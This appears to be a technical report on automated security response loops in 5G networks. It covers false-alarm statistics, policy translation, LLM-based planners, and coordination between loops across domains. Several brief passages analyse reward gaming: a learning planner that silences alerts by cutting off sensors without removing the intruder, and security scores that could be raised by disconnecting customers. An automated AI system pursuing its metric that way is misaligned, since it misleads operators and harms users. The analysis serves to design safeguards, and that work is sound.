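In a hypothetical city with 100,000 connected vehicles, 100 of them malicious, π is 0.1%. The detection rates come from SUCCESS-6G (2025), the project behind the vehicle testbed, and the false-positive rates come from the previous section.

| Attack | Detection rate | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98.72% | 1.16% | 99 | 1,159 | 7.8% |
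| Disruptive Sybil | 92.14% | 6.57% | 92 | 6,563 | 1.4% |

A detector that catches almost every plain attacker would still be wrong about more than nine in ten of the vehicles it flags. People who assume that a 1% false-positive rate makes an alert 99% likely to be right are committing the base-rate fallacy. For half of the flagged vehicles in this city to be attackers, the false-positive rate for the plain attack would have to fall to about 0.1%, less than a tenth of the measured rate.

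The calculation assumes that the detector classifies each vehicle once and that the testbed's rates for individual samples of behaviour apply to whole vehicles. If one alert were enough to flag a vehicle, repeated classification would lower precision. The share of attackers is only an illustration, and precision would be higher during a mass infection.

Alerts with low precision can still be useful. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of how researchers evaluate intrusion detectors, uses lift, which is the precision of a detector's alerts divided by the precision of random alerts. For the plain attack the lift is about 78, so a flagged vehicle is about 78 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random. That is a good reason to inspect the vehicle more closely, but not to disconnect it.

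*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a working security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were true attacks, or about two to 13 a day. Another 27% were failed attempts, and 49% were correct matches on activity that turned out to have a legitimate business reason. Better pattern-matching wouldn't remove these legitimate-activity alerts, because the activity did match the detector's rule.

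### Why published precision is above 90%

SUCCESS-6G reports a precision of 99.41% for the plain attack and 92.98% for the disruptive Sybil attack. These figures come from the same tests as the rates in the table, but precision also depends on the share of samples that are malicious. Solving the formula for π shows that this share was about two-thirds in the plain test and about half in the Sybil test. Attackers would be expected to make up a smaller share of the cars in a city, which would lower the precision.

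Test sets often contain a large share of attack traffic, partly because a flood attack produces so many packets. Niboucha and colleagues point out that if researchers count each packet as a separate case, a detector that labels all traffic malicious can score over 80% accuracy. Scoring rules can also make a detector look better than it is. *Where the Numbers Come From* describes a rule that doesn't count a false alarm as an error if it lies within two steps of a real target in a graph of system activity.

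Alemayehu and colleagues found other faults in the data when they audited three public datasets. One contained so many duplicate records that a model could succeed by recognising near-copies of its training examples. As used in the audit, none of the three mixed attack and normal traffic in the order in which it was captured. They also warn against shuffling records before splitting them into training and test sets, because this puts neighbouring records from the same attack in both.

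Researchers have even less data to choose from for mobile networks. *5G-NIDD* (2022), a dataset from a real 5G testbed, has two attack sources, two base stations and eight types of denial-of-service attack. *Diff-DDoS* (2026) reports that no public, labelled call records show such attacks cell by cell, and tests its detector on records from Milan with synthetic attacks added. Researchers can use data like these to compare detectors, but not to learn how many false alarms an operator's own customers would cause.

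### When traffic changes after training

A detector's error rates hold only while traffic resembles the data used to measure them. A software update can change how often a million phones contact their servers, and a new model of electricity meter may register in a pattern absent from the training data. Engineers call the resulting loss of accuracy model drift. Anomaly detectors usually raise more false alarms when this happens, because their definition of normal is out of date.

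Detectors can also struggle with new attacks. SUCCESS-6G tested a roadside detector on two Sybil attacks that were absent from its training data. On its own, the detector caught about half the malicious samples, with a precision below 50%. After further training with examples from other roadside units that had been exposed to a wider range of attacks, it caught more than 98%.

Precision, however, rose only to about 56%, and overall accuracy was about the same. A detector that called every vehicle malicious would score about 55% on both measures, because attacks made up 55% of the test set. The published figures imply that the improved detector flagged more than 90% of the legitimate samples. An automated response that banned every flagged vehicle would therefore have banned most legitimate ones.

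### Corroboration from other domains

One remedy for false alarms is to act only when a second source agrees. The benefit is easiest to see in odds. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) states that the odds that a flagged case is a real target equal the odds before the flag multiplied by d/f, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. In the example city, the odds start at 1 to 999. One alert for the plain attack multiplies them by 85, raising them to 85 to 999, which is a precision of about 8%.

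A second detector that was equally good and made its mistakes independently would again multiply the odds that a flagged vehicle is an attacker by 85. About 97 attackers and 13 legitimate vehicles would remain flagged, a precision of 88%. For the disruptive Sybil attack, adding a second detector would raise precision only to about 16%, and 15 of the 100 attackers would go undetected.

Independence between the two detectors is a strong assumption. If both rely on message rates and the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 580 legitimate vehicles would stay flagged, and precision for the plain attack would be about 14% instead of 88%. A second source helps only if it flags a larger share of attackers than of the legitimate devices the first source wrongly flagged. An operator can check this on past false alarms before relying on the second source.

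Sources in different network domains can all be accurate and still not show whether an attack is under way. After a blackout, the radio sites, the core and the cloud servers all record a surge in activity, but these records don't show what caused it. Evidence about the cause would be more useful, such as a notice from the electricity company or a sign that the devices have contacted a server known to control malware.

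Researchers have so far tested mostly weaker forms of corroboration. Alemayehu and colleagues combined a neural network with a small decision tree. With thresholds set to allow about 1% false positives, the pair missed 0.08% of attacks on one dataset, compared with 0.26% for the network alone and 0.17% for the tree alone. But both models read the same flow records, so they could miss the same attacks. When the researchers held back a day of mostly unfamiliar attacks for testing, the decision depended on the tree alone.

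### Repeated observation

A loop can also wait for the same device to look suspicious again before banning it. One version of MonB5G's decision engine does this if middling scores dominate an event. It puts the devices on an untrusted list and bans those that return to the list more than twice. If high scores dominate, it bans the devices at once. Niboucha and colleagues tested only the simpler engine with a single threshold, so the benefit of the list is unknown.

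Waiting for repeated alerts filters out most random errors, but many errors have a lasting cause. If all errors were random, requiring three alerts in a row for the plain attack would leave less than one false ban in the example city and still catch 96 of the 100 attackers. But the testbed's four-message limit, for instance, would flag the same fast-sending legitimate vehicles every time. Legitimate devices also accumulate alerts if the tally never expires. A sensor that the detector wrongly flags in 3% of events would get its third alert after about 100 events on average.

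A more promising approach is to use a different method for the second check than for the first. *Quarantining Malicious IoT Devices in Intelligent Sliced Mobile Networks* (2024) proposes a light check on all traffic, followed by deep packet inspection of suspect flows only. The original aim was to save computing power, but inspecting the contents can also reveal whether a burst of traffic was legitimate. Deep inspection takes time, however, and encryption may hide the contents.

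### Calibrated scores and false-alarm budgets

Many detectors attach a score to each alert, and a loop could reserve harsh actions for high scores. This is safe only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the alerts with a score of 0.9 are real. MonB5G's score, which Niboucha and colleagues call a probability, measures how far a count exceeds a bound, so it is not calibrated in this sense.

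A score that is well calibrated on test data can also be misleading in use if attacks are rarer in the real network. If half the test cases were attacks, evidence that correctly scored 99% in testing gives only a 9% probability of attack in a network where one device in 1,000 is malicious. Operators can correct for this themselves if they have a reasonable estimate of how common attackers are.

Alemayehu and colleagues avoid part of the problem by setting the alert threshold so that the detector flags no more than a fixed share of normal traffic in a validation set, such as 1%. Their analysis shows that, even under ideal conditions, this rule exceeds the limit on new traffic about half the time. With 20,000 independent normal validation samples, a 1% limit allows 200 false alarms. Allowing only 176 would cut the risk of exceeding the limit on new traffic to 5%. The problem is worse when samples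 overlap or traffic changes.

A false-alarm budget may be too generous even when the detector stays within it. At 1%, the example city would still have 999 false alerts for at most 100 true ones. Alemayehu and colleagues designed their detector to raise alerts without interfering with traffic, and say any automated response based on it would need its own hazard assessment.

### Automated retraining

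The remedy for drift is to update the model as traffic changes. According to Romero and Suyama, 3GPP added model accuracy monitoring to the NWDAF in Release 18. *Towards Zero Touch Networks* (Yang, Naser and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that goes further and automates the whole cycle. It chooses and tunes its own models, learns from each new record and uses two drift detectors to decide when to update. One detector compares recent results with older ones, and the other checks whether errors are coming closer together.

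The system performed well on CICIDS2017, a public intrusion dataset. But every record in that dataset already has a correct label, so the system can learn at once whether it was right. An operator has to investigate each alert to find out. At 75 minutes per alert, the figure in Prophet Security's survey, labelling the 1,258 plain-attack alerts in the example city would take nearly 1,600 hours. Without those labels, the model may learn its own mistakes as if they were correct, or gradually accept a slow attack as normal.

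Automatic containment makes accurate labels even harder to get. Once the system has disconnected a car, the car sends no more messages that could show it was harmless, so the ban can look like a success in the records. An operator can keep some of this evidence by monitoring the devices behind a random sample of alerts without disconnecting them, and having analysts determine which ones were attacking.

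## How an alarm becomes a response and a policy

After an alert identifies a suspected attack, the closed loop has to choose an action, write it as a policy, check that policy against others in force and turn it into commands for particular equipment. Software can check the later steps fairly well, but it is much worse at detecting that it chose the wrong action.

### From an alert to device settings

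In the INSPIRE-5Gplus design, an alert passes through three components before anything in the network changes. Chollon, Ayed and colleagues describe the sequence in *ETSI ZSM Driven Security Management in Future Networks*. Suppose the analytics report that the infected cameras are flooding the hospital's booking server:

1. The Decision Engine considers the alert and the current state of the network, and chooses to filter the cameras' requests.
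2. The Policy and SSLA Manager adapts this choice to the operator's rules and contracts. If the hospital's SSLA guarantees that clinics can always reach the booking server, the manager adds an exception for them.
3. The Security Orchestrator translates the policy into settings for switches and firewalls, and applies them.

The components exchange policies in languages that *Semantic-Aware Security Orchestration in SDN/NFV-Enabled IoT Systems* (2020) describes for an earlier EU project, ANASTACIA. The High-level Security Policy Language (HSPL) uses everyday names, so that people without technical training can write in it. The Medium-level Security Policy Language (MSPL) adds addresses, protocols and techniques, but doesn't depend on any one manufacturer's equipment. The camera policy might look like this in words:

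| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| HSPL | Stop the infected cameras from overloading the booking service, but let the clinics through. |
| MSPL | For ten minutes, drop web requests from these camera addresses to the booking server's address and port. Allow requests from these clinic addresses. |
| Device settings | In each switch concerned, one rule forwards packets from the clinics, another drops packets from the cameras, and a timer deletes both after 600 seconds. |

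Translating HSPL into MSPL replaces names with real values, such as the booking service's address and port. Translating MSPL into device settings produces commands for a specific product, so the same policy can configure two different makes of firewall. Both steps rely on a model of the network that monitoring software keeps up to date. If the model contains an old address for the booking service, the system will translate a sensible policy into a filter on the wrong server.

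Policies can also have priorities and dependencies. For example, an operator could require that a filter start only after a traffic probe is running. Translation takes little time. When the vehicle testbed set up its protected slice, SUCCESS-6G measured an average of 0.17 seconds for translation and 0.97 seconds for planning the order of enforcement.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has drafts on similar methods. *I2NSF Framework for Security Management* (2025) covers policy translation and closed-loop control, and proposes an audit system so that nobody can later deny having issued a configuration command. *An Integrated Security Service System* (2025) applies intent translation to the 5G edge and connects it to core functions, including the NWDAF.

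### The life cycle of a security agreement

A policy can enter this chain in two ways. Before any attack, a customer orders a slice with an SSLA. The end-to-end orchestrator splits the agreement into one package of policies per domain and sends out the packages in order of priority. After an alert, the Decision Engine issues countermeasures to restore the security promised in the SSLA. In Chollon and colleagues' design, the orchestrator sends these policies individually by priority, so an urgent filter doesn't have to wait for the rest of a package.

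ETSI's *Security SLA assurance in 5G network slices*, a 2022 proposal for a demonstration led by Telefónica, sets out both routes. *ZSM Framework for Autonomous Security Service Level Agreement Life-Cycle Management* reports the results of building it. The customer wanted a private 5G network, and the security service level agreement (SSLA) required an encrypted link between the radio network and the core, plus protection against misuse of the core's computers. The system turned these requirements into a list of capabilities, chose a domain for each, and had the whole slice running in under 300 seconds.

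The researchers then simulated an intruder who used the core's servers to mine cryptocurrency. A traffic analyser detected unusual traffic at the core's registration function, the AMF, after an average of 87 milliseconds. Locally, the Decision Engine replaced the vulnerable function with a more reliable version. At the end-to-end level, it searched other domains for the same weakness and applied countermeasures there.

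The local response took up to 20 seconds, while the end-to-end response took less than 10, even though it involved more domains. The researchers explain that the attack had overloaded the servers in the domain that had to repair itself. An automated response that runs on the equipment under attack can therefore slow down when operators need it most.

The Decision Engine also keeps trust scores, which influence its choice of software and domains. After the alert, it lowered the scores of the affected function and domain and raised the score of the traffic analyser. In the published sequence, nobody confirms the alert before the scores change, so a false alarm would raise the score of the analyser that produced it.

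### Checking policies for conflicts

Before the orchestrator enforces a policy, a conflict detector compares it with the policies already in force. Chollon and colleagues built theirs on Pyke, a program that draws conclusions from facts and rules. It loads the active policies first and then adds the new ones, marked as pending. It looks for three main kinds of problem:

- Duplicates: the same policy is already in force.
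- Contradictions: one policy allows an action that another denies. If an infected camera at a clinic uses one of the clinic's addresses, for example, the camera policy would both allow and drop its requests.
- Missing capabilities: a policy requires something that a domain can't do. To encrypt traffic between two domains, both must support the same protocol and settings.

If the detector finds a conflict, it raises an alert, stops the process and leaves the Decision Engine to find another solution. This prevents the equipment from receiving contradictory orders, but the attack continues in the meantime. The check also covers only policies, so two loops that are already running can still work against each other, which is a problem of coordination between domains.

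The larger limitation is that a policy can be consistent with every other policy and still be wrong for the situation. The conflict detector doesn't check the evidence behind a policy, so a filter based on a false alarm passes as easily as one based on a real attack. An order to disconnect every camera in the city would also pass, unless an existing policy protected some of them. Engineers can add rules for conflicts they discover, but not for every mistaken diagnosis. The quality of the response therefore depends mainly on the planner, the component that proposes it.

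### Fixed rules and playbooks

The simplest planner uses fixed rules. Security teams often combine these rules into a playbook, a list of steps for a given kind of alert. The steps for the camera attack might be to cap the traffic, wait two minutes, and then filter it if the server is still overloaded.

An engineer can read a playbook before an attack, test every branch and know the harshest action it allows. But a playbook only covers attacks that someone foresaw. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing LLM-Based Security Automation with Customized Group Relative Policy Optimization*, argue that handwritten rules and response templates often fail against attacks with several stages or well-disguised behaviour. They also point out that many systems only recommend a response and leave a person to carry it out.

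The researchers making this criticism are proposing an alternative, and they don't discuss one advantage of a narrow playbook. If no rule matches, the system can leave the network as it is and alert an engineer. That may be better than improvising a disruptive action such as disconnecting a slice.

### A planner that learns by trial and error

A planner can also learn its responses through reinforcement learning, which the vehicle testbed's detector also uses. INSPIRE-5Gplus uses it for moving-target defence. This defence changes parts of the network from time to time, for instance by moving a function to another server, so that what an attacker has learnt about the network goes out of date.

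Chollon and colleagues give the planner three objectives: keep the cost of its operations low, reduce an attacker's chance of success, and keep network performance stable. To estimate the attacker's chance of success, the system scans network functions for known vulnerabilities, sorts these by the type of attack they allow, and calculates how much each move would help. The planner keeps learning from the results of its actions.

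The three objectives conflict. Moving a function every minute would frustrate attackers but would use a lot of computing power and could disrupt calls. The planner balances the objectives according to the weights its designers choose, so their judgement remains part of every decision. That judgement is harder to see than in a playbook, because nobody can tell from the weights how the planner will behave.

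The same planner can respond to alerts, and it learns which actions work by observing whether the alerts stop. But alerts also stop when an attacker pauses, or when the response cuts off the sensor that was sending them. A planner with this reward could therefore learn to stop alerts without removing the intruder. The design lets administrators limit this risk by replacing the learned response with a known remedy.

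### Language models as planners

Large language models can propose responses to attacks that no playbook covers, because they draw on general knowledge of networks and can read alerts in many formats. Researchers have tested how well this works in two recent systems.

Cao and colleagues built SecLoop, which covers the whole cycle from alert to feedback. It summarises the alerts and gives the summary to a fairly small language model, along with a description of the environment and a list of security tools. The model writes several strategies, each listing the tools to use and their settings. SecLoop then tries each strategy in a separate pair of virtual machines, one attacking and the other defending.

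The results train the model through an algorithm called SA-GRPO (security-aware group relative policy optimization). Each strategy is judged on four points:

- The format reward is 1 if the answer has the required structure and 0 if not.
- The execution reward is 1 if the commands run without error and 0 if not.
- The evaluation reward runs from 0 to 1, and reaches 1 if no alarms follow the response.
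- A penalty, based on a second language model's opinion, discourages extreme measures.

The algorithm compares each strategy with the others written for the same alert. If strategy i has reward Rᵢ, its advantage is:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)

G is the number of strategies in the group, seven in the main experiments. If the average reward is 0.6, a strategy with a reward of 0.9 has an advantage of 0.3, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar strategies and less likely to produce those below the average. The model can therefore learn without experts labelling the right answer to each alert.

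Cao and colleagues count a strategy as correct if it runs, defends against the attack and doesn't disrupt the defended system. By this measure, SecLoop was correct 92.71% of the time on a server and took 0.74 seconds. On small edge computers it was correct 91.35% of the time but took 48.19 seconds, longer than the 35-second floods that Cloudflare has recorded. Removing the penalty for extreme measures cut accuracy by an average of 10%, which suggests that the model chooses harmful responses more often without it.

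These results are encouraging, but the test was easier than real containment in several ways. The defending machine applied its measures before the attacking machine launched its attack. A correct strategy therefore blocked a repeat of a known attack, but didn't necessarily remove an intruder who was already inside. Every test also included an attack, so the accuracy figure doesn't show what SecLoop would do after a false alarm. The "real-world" tests used small Nvidia computers, a laptop and a desktop machine, not base stations or core functions. The published figure also doesn't separate strategies that failed to stop the attack from those that broke the service, although an operator would want to know which was more common.

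Wen, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *MobiLLM*, gave their language model less freedom. MobiLLM protects radio networks that follow O-RAN, a set of open specifications that let software from different companies work together. It uses three agents, each with a separate job:

1. The first gathers logs and measurements, and decides whether an alert is a real threat.
2. The second matches the threat to an entry in FiGHT, a public catalogue of attacks on 5G networks and their remedies, maintained by the US research organisation MITRE.
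3. The third turns the remedy into a plan, using only a small set of functions that people have written and checked.

The model can choose a function and supply its settings, but a fixed script carries out the work. If the available functions can't apply the remedy, the agent passes the catalogue's advice to an engineer. A person must approve every configuration change before it takes effect.

The researchers ran the system five times on each of ten recorded attack samples. It ranked the correct catalogue entry for the attack among its top three suggestions in 94% of runs, and first in about 70%. It was less reliable at responding, calling the correct tools in 64% of runs.

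In one successful case, a misconfigured base station had made phones communicate without encryption. MobiLLM proposed removing the unencrypted options from the configuration and made the change after a person approved it. The drawback is that the base station software must restart before the change takes effect.

MobiLLM's most instructive failure involved an attacker who intercepts messages to a phone and tricks it into revealing its permanent subscriber number. The system usually found the right catalogue entry, but then proposed protecting the connection against altered messages. That protection starts only after the phone and network have authenticated each other, so it wouldn't have stopped the attack, which happens earlier. The plan still might have passed a conflict check, because it used a real security feature. In five runs, the system never called the correct tools for this attack.

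Wen and colleagues blame the model's shallow knowledge of mobile standards and suggest training a specialised one. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. Today's stronger models might avoid this error but could still make others.

That is a good reason to enforce limits outside the model, as MobiLLM does with its fixed scripts. Cao and colleagues plan similar limits for SecLoop, using an independent "guardian" model and formal checks before execution.

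### Security scores as goals

All these planners respond to particular attacks. Intent-based security management instead starts from a general goal. *Measuring Security in 5G and Future Networks*, by Abdelrazek, ElMalki and colleagues (2025) at the equipment maker Ericsson, proposes expressing that goal as a number. In one example, an operator asks for a security score of 70% across the radio, transport and core domains. Each domain measures its own score. If the radio network's score is too low, its software reports which measurement is mainly responsible, and the loop can look for a remedy.

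The score depends on how exposed the network is to attack, how serious its vulnerabilities are, and how effective its protections are. In the researchers' example of effectiveness, an operator wants both encryption and a check for altered messages on a radio link but has only one of them, so coverage is 0.5. The base station also lists "no encryption" as its preferred setting, which reduces correctness from 1 by the share of the cell's capacity in use. With 100 phones in a cell designed for 300, correctness is about 0.67, and effectiveness is 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.33.

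The penalty is a reasonable measure of how many people the mistake affects, but it is a risky goal for an automated system. If every phone left the cell, the penalty would disappear and effectiveness would rise to 0.5, even though nobody had corrected the setting. A loop with no other goal could raise its score by disconnecting customers. The exposure formula has a similar weakness, because switching off half the cells would halve the result if nothing else changed.

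Averages can also hide a serious problem. Abdelrazek and colleagues score a domain's configuration errors by taking the mean across its network functions. If one function in a hundred had the worst possible score of 1 and the others were perfect, the domain would score 0.01, even though an attacker may need only that one function.

A companion paper, *Managing Differentiated Secure Connectivity using Intents* (Abdelrazek and Rebecchi, 2025), argues that numerical goals are more flexible than the SSLAs in INSPIRE-5Gplus, because those agreements often specify a solution, such as encryption with a 128-bit key. With a goal, the system could use a longer key where the network is exposed and a shorter one where the data is less sensitive. The goal would come with limits, so that the system couldn't improve security by ruining performance.

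Their "advanced" level of protection requires safeguards on at least 80% of the points an attacker could target. Up to a fifth can therefore remain unprotected, and attackers don't choose their targets at random. The researchers eventually want to replace this kind of goal with performance goals, such as detecting radio attacks within 200 milliseconds on average. But a detector that immediately flagged every phone would also meet that goal, so it would need to be combined with a limit on false alarms.

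These scores help find missing protections and compare parts of a network, but they are not yet a measure of safety. Abdelrazek and colleagues did not validate their formulas experimentally, estimate the score's uncertainty or develop ways to explain it to human supervisors, and left all three for future work. A high score also doesn't show that a response to a particular alert is right, since a well-protected network can still disconnect the wrong person.

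### When to act before a review

Once a planner has proposed a response, the loop can apply it immediately or wait for a person to review it. A simple illustrative model helps to compare the two. Suppose that:

- p is the probability that the alert is a real attack;
- r is the damage a real attack does per minute;
- c is the harm the response does per minute to an innocent user;
- T is the number of minutes until a person reviews the case.

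Assume that the response stops the attack completely, that the reviewer is always right, and that the attack would last until the review. Waiting then costs p·r·T on average, while acting first costs (1 − p)·c·T. Acting first is better if:

p·r·T > (1 − p)·c·T

T cancels from both sides, leaving r/c > (1 − p)/p. A slow reviewer alone therefore doesn't justify acting first. A longer wait gives a real attack more time to do damage, but it also leaves an innocent user cut off for longer. The decision depends on how likely the alert is to be right and how harmful the attack is compared with the response.

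The precision figures from the example city give very different answers:

| Alert | Probability of a real attack | How harmful the attack must be, relative to the response |
|---|---|---|
| Disruptive Sybil attack, one detector | 1.4% | More than 70 times |
| Plain attack, one detector | 8% | More than about 12 times |
| Plain attack, two independent detectors | 88% | More than about 0.14 times |

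With two independent detectors, acting first could be reasonable even if the response did several times as much harm per minute as the attack. In many cases, better evidence therefore helps more than a faster decision.

The case for acting first is even weaker when attacks are short. If a flood lasts five minutes but the review takes 75, the attack does damage for only five minutes, while a wrongly blocked user stays blocked for all 75. For acting first to be worthwhile at a precision of 8%, the attack would have to be more than about 170 times as harmful per minute as the response. If the block expired automatically after ten minutes, the figure would fall to about 23. An automatic time limit can therefore strengthen the case for automation more than a faster detector can.

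Permanent damage changes the result, because it doesn't grow steadily with time. Suppose p is 8%, the response does 1 unit of harm a minute to an innocent user, and a real attack does 5 units a minute. Under the basic rule, the loop should wait. Now suppose that after ten minutes the attacker also finishes copying the subscriber database, which does another 100 units of permanent damage.

| Time until review | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting first | Better choice |
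|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.0 | 4.6 | Wait |
| 12 minutes | 12.8 | 11.0 | Act first |
| 60 minutes | 32.0 | 55.2 | Wait |

The time until review now matters, but a longer wait doesn't always favour automation. After an hour, the harm to innocent users outweighs the chance of saving the database. In this example, the expected loss is lowest, at no more than about 4 units, when a person reviews the alert within ten minutes.

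A response can also do permanent harm. If disconnecting an innocent vehicle immediately caused 20 units of lasting harm, for instance by contributing to a crash, the expected harm from acting first with a 12-minute review would rise from 11.0 to 29.4 units, and waiting would again be the better choice.

The loop also has milder options than disconnecting the device. Suppose a speed limit prevents 80% of the attack's damage and causes a tenth as much disruption as disconnection. With the same values for p, r and c, and no permanent damage, it would prevent an average of 0.32 units of damage a minute and cause 0.09 units of harm. The speed limit would be justified before a review, even though disconnection would not.

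To use such a model, an operator needs a realistic value for each quantity. The operator can estimate p from past alerts and r from past attacks. The harm to innocent users, c, is harder to estimate because trials such as the one on the vehicle testbed did not measure it.

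## How a response is coordinated across network domains

When a response involves several domains, their closed loops must act in a workable order, while other loops in the same network may be running with different goals. Standards bodies have described this coordination in some detail, but researchers have tested only its simpler parts.

### Hierarchies and peers

ETSI's *Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM); Closed-Loop Automation; Part 1* (2021) allows two kinds of relationship between closed loops. In a hierarchy, one loop is authorised to control certain aspects of another. Peer loops can influence each other's behaviour, but neither is responsible for the other.

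In a hierarchy, an upper loop delegates by giving a lower loop a goal and limits on what it may do alone. In the camera attack, the end-to-end loop might tell the radio domain's loop to keep the cameras' traffic below a set level without disconnecting any of them. The lower loop acknowledges the goal, but may negotiate first if it can achieve only part of it. If it later can't meet the goal with the means it controls, it escalates the problem to the upper loop and can include what it has already tried. ETSI doesn't require the upper loop to acknowledge an escalation, so if the message is lost, the lower loop could keep waiting for help.

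Peer loops instead cooperate by exchanging goals and information and adjusting their own policies to avoid conflicts. They can also request help from each other. For example, the radio loops of two neighbouring cities could share a list of infected cameras without involving a higher level. But if their decisions conflict, neither loop can overrule the other. ETSI expects local loops to conflict at times, because the best result for one domain may not be the best for the whole service. It therefore requires the upper loops in a hierarchy to be able to coordinate the decisions of the lower ones.

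### The enforcement plan in INSPIRE-5Gplus

INSPIRE-5Gplus coordinates responses through a hierarchy. In the design Chollon and colleagues describe, each domain's Decision Engine can respond to an alert immediately and also forward it to the end-to-end level. For example, if one domain stops an attacker who is guessing passwords, the end-to-end level can pass the same countermeasure to the other domains. A domain that lacks the means to respond forwards the alert and leaves the decision to the end-to-end level.

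The end-to-end Security Orchestrator then checks what each domain can do and splits the overall policy into an enforcement plan, an ordered set of policies for the domains. The order depends on whether the system is setting up a slice or responding to an attack. Suppose a plan contains these four policies, where a higher number is more urgent:

| Domain | Policy | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | Block the infected cameras | 9 |
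| Radio | Install an extra traffic probe | 2 |
| Core | Refuse new sessions from the cameras | 7 |
| Cloud | Start a second booking server | 5 |

During set-up, policies are sent in packages, and each package takes the priority of its most urgent policy. The radio package would go first, so its probe would go before the core's more urgent policy. After an alert, policies are sent separately, and the probe goes last.

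Chollon and colleagues don't explain what happens to policies already in force if a domain later in the plan fails. In their system, a response is successful when the probe that detected the threat no longer detects it. But a probe in the radio network can't detect whether the response has broken something in the cloud.

### Two loops in conflict

A security loop can also conflict with a loop that has nothing to do with security. Suppose an edge site near the hospital has its own gateway, which serves 2,000 phones. A security loop detects that a server at the site is attacking the core, and decides to isolate the site by closing its links to the rest of the network. Meanwhile, the regional gateway is overloaded, so a performance loop decides to move another 3,000 phones to the edge site.

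Each decision is sensible on its own, but together they would leave those 3,000 phones on a gateway that can't forward their traffic. The problem could also get worse by itself, because an isolated site carries little traffic. A performance loop that measures only load would treat the site as having spare capacity and send more phones there.

ETSI sets out a timeline of coordination steps, from T0 to T4. Each offers a chance to catch the conflict:

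| Time | Coordination step | What it could do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| T0, typically when the operator creates a loop | Identify which loops can affect each other, and align their goals | Change the performance loop's goal to balancing load among sites that are not isolated |
| T1, before execution | Compare action plans and choose the best combination | Send the 3,000 phones to a third site |
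| T2, once execution starts | Enable or disable particular actions | Stop the performance loop from using the edge site until the isolation ends |
| T3, when loops act on the same resource | Decide which loop may proceed, for instance by priority | Let the security loop isolate the site and block the move |
| T4, after execution | Assess the effects and find a remedy | Trace the failed connections to the two actions, and move the phones back |

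The earliest step is the most valuable because a better goal prevents the conflict every time. But this step works only if a person or software identifies that the two loops can interfere with each other.

Comparing action plans can miss conflicts between them. ETSI's conflict check uses the resources each plan targets and the time scheduled for each action. If the security plan lists only the transport links and the performance plan lists only the phones and the gateway, they share no resource and may both pass. Detecting the conflict also requires a map showing that the gateway depends on those links. INSPIRE-5Gplus would miss the conflict too, because its detector checks only security policies.

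Priority can also fail if the coordinator uses it only to decide which action runs first. Isolating the site and then moving the phones to it causes the same outage as doing both at once, so the coordinator has to cancel the second action or send it back for a new decision.

By T4, users have lost their connections, and one of the two actions has to be undone. Reopening the links would restore service but let the attack resume. Moving the phones back is safer, provided the software can work out that the two actions together caused the outage and that neither loop malfunctioned.

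ETSI has specified some of these steps more fully than others. The T1 service must report conflicting plans and may recommend a better combination. The T2 service must be able to enable and disable actions, but ETSI left most of the capabilities for T2 to T4 to future work. ETSI requires every loop to have a priority, but doesn't specify how to use priorities to resolve a conflict.

### When a domain acts late or only partly succeeds

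Even a plan without conflicts can go wrong during execution. ETSI's *Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM); Closed-Loop Automation; Part 3* (2023) suggests that a loop should record three properties of each action. Efficiency is whether the action worked on its intended targets, impact is whether it achieved its purpose without causing new problems, and latency is how long it took to have an effect. ETSI's example is a loop that moves phones from an overloaded 4G network to 5G. Some phones may have no 5G coverage, which lowers efficiency. If the rest overload the 5G network, impact is low even though most phones moved.

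At the edge site, a careful plan would have the core move the 2,000 existing phones to other gateways before the transport domain closes the links. Suppose the core moves 50 phones a second, so the move takes 40 seconds. Closing the links after ten seconds would disconnect the 1,500 phones that hadn't moved, while waiting for the core to finish would let the attack continue for another 30 seconds. The end-to-end loop therefore needs a deadline as well as a sequence of steps, and a rule for any phones that haven't moved by then.

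A partly completed response can be worse than none. If the site has three links and the transport domain closes only two, users have to share one congested link, which the attacker can still use. An end-to-end loop that counted completed commands might report that the response was two-thirds complete, even though it had disrupted the service without containing the attacker.

Delays between domains are normal. In the vehicle testbed, the ban in the second domain took effect about 11 seconds after the local filter. A plan that treats the two as simultaneous would be wrong about the state of the network during that gap. ETSI recommends that loops measure the latency of their actions and choose actions that can take effect before the damage becomes serious.

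ETSI also warns that a loop running in a central data centre can lose contact with remote equipment, which may be unacceptable for security. Isolating a site could cause this loss of contact. If commands travel over the same links as user traffic, closing those links also blocks the command to reopen them. A separate management connection would avoid this, as would a timer at the site that reopens the links automatically.

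A similar gap can open if an engineer pauses the end-to-end loop halfway through a plan. ETSI expects the loops below it to pause too in most cases, but says independent ones may keep running. ETSI proposes including an instruction for the lower loops in the pause command.

### What 3GPP has added

3GPP began with assurance loops, which keep the quality of a slice at the promised level. Its requirements for them are in TS 28.535, which ETSI published as *LTE; 5G; Management and orchestration; Management services for communication service assurance; Requirements* (2024). The companion specification, TS 28.536 (new ETSI edition, November 2025), defines how to represent a loop and connect it to a slice or part of one. It includes two simple protections against conflicts. The management system can disable a loop, and an operator can list settings that the loop may not change. An operator could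 use the list to stop a performance loop from changing an isolated gateway's settings, but someone or something would have to update the list in time.

Release 19 goes much further. ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Management Aspects of Closed Control Loops* (2025), also known as 3GPP's TS 28.567, covers closed loops in general and sorts their conflicts by cause:

- In a scope conflict, one loop changes something that another measures. Isolating the edge site is an example, because it alters the load figures that the performance loop reads.
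- In a trigger-time conflict, loops start in the wrong order. One might tune the handover of phones between cells just before another switches off a cell to save energy.
- In an action conflict, two loops want different values for the same setting. If one adds computing capacity to a slice for speed and the other removes it to save energy, the capacity can swing back and forth indefinitely.
- In a metric-value conflict, loops change different settings that affect the same result. Tilting an antenna to reduce interference, for instance, can spoil the handovers that another loop is trying to improve.

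The specification considers three ways to organise coordination. Loops could coordinate directly, but the number of messages might overload the system. A central coordinator could make all the changes, but that would give it too much responsibility. 3GPP recommends a compromise in which each loop carries out its own actions after consulting a shared coordinator.

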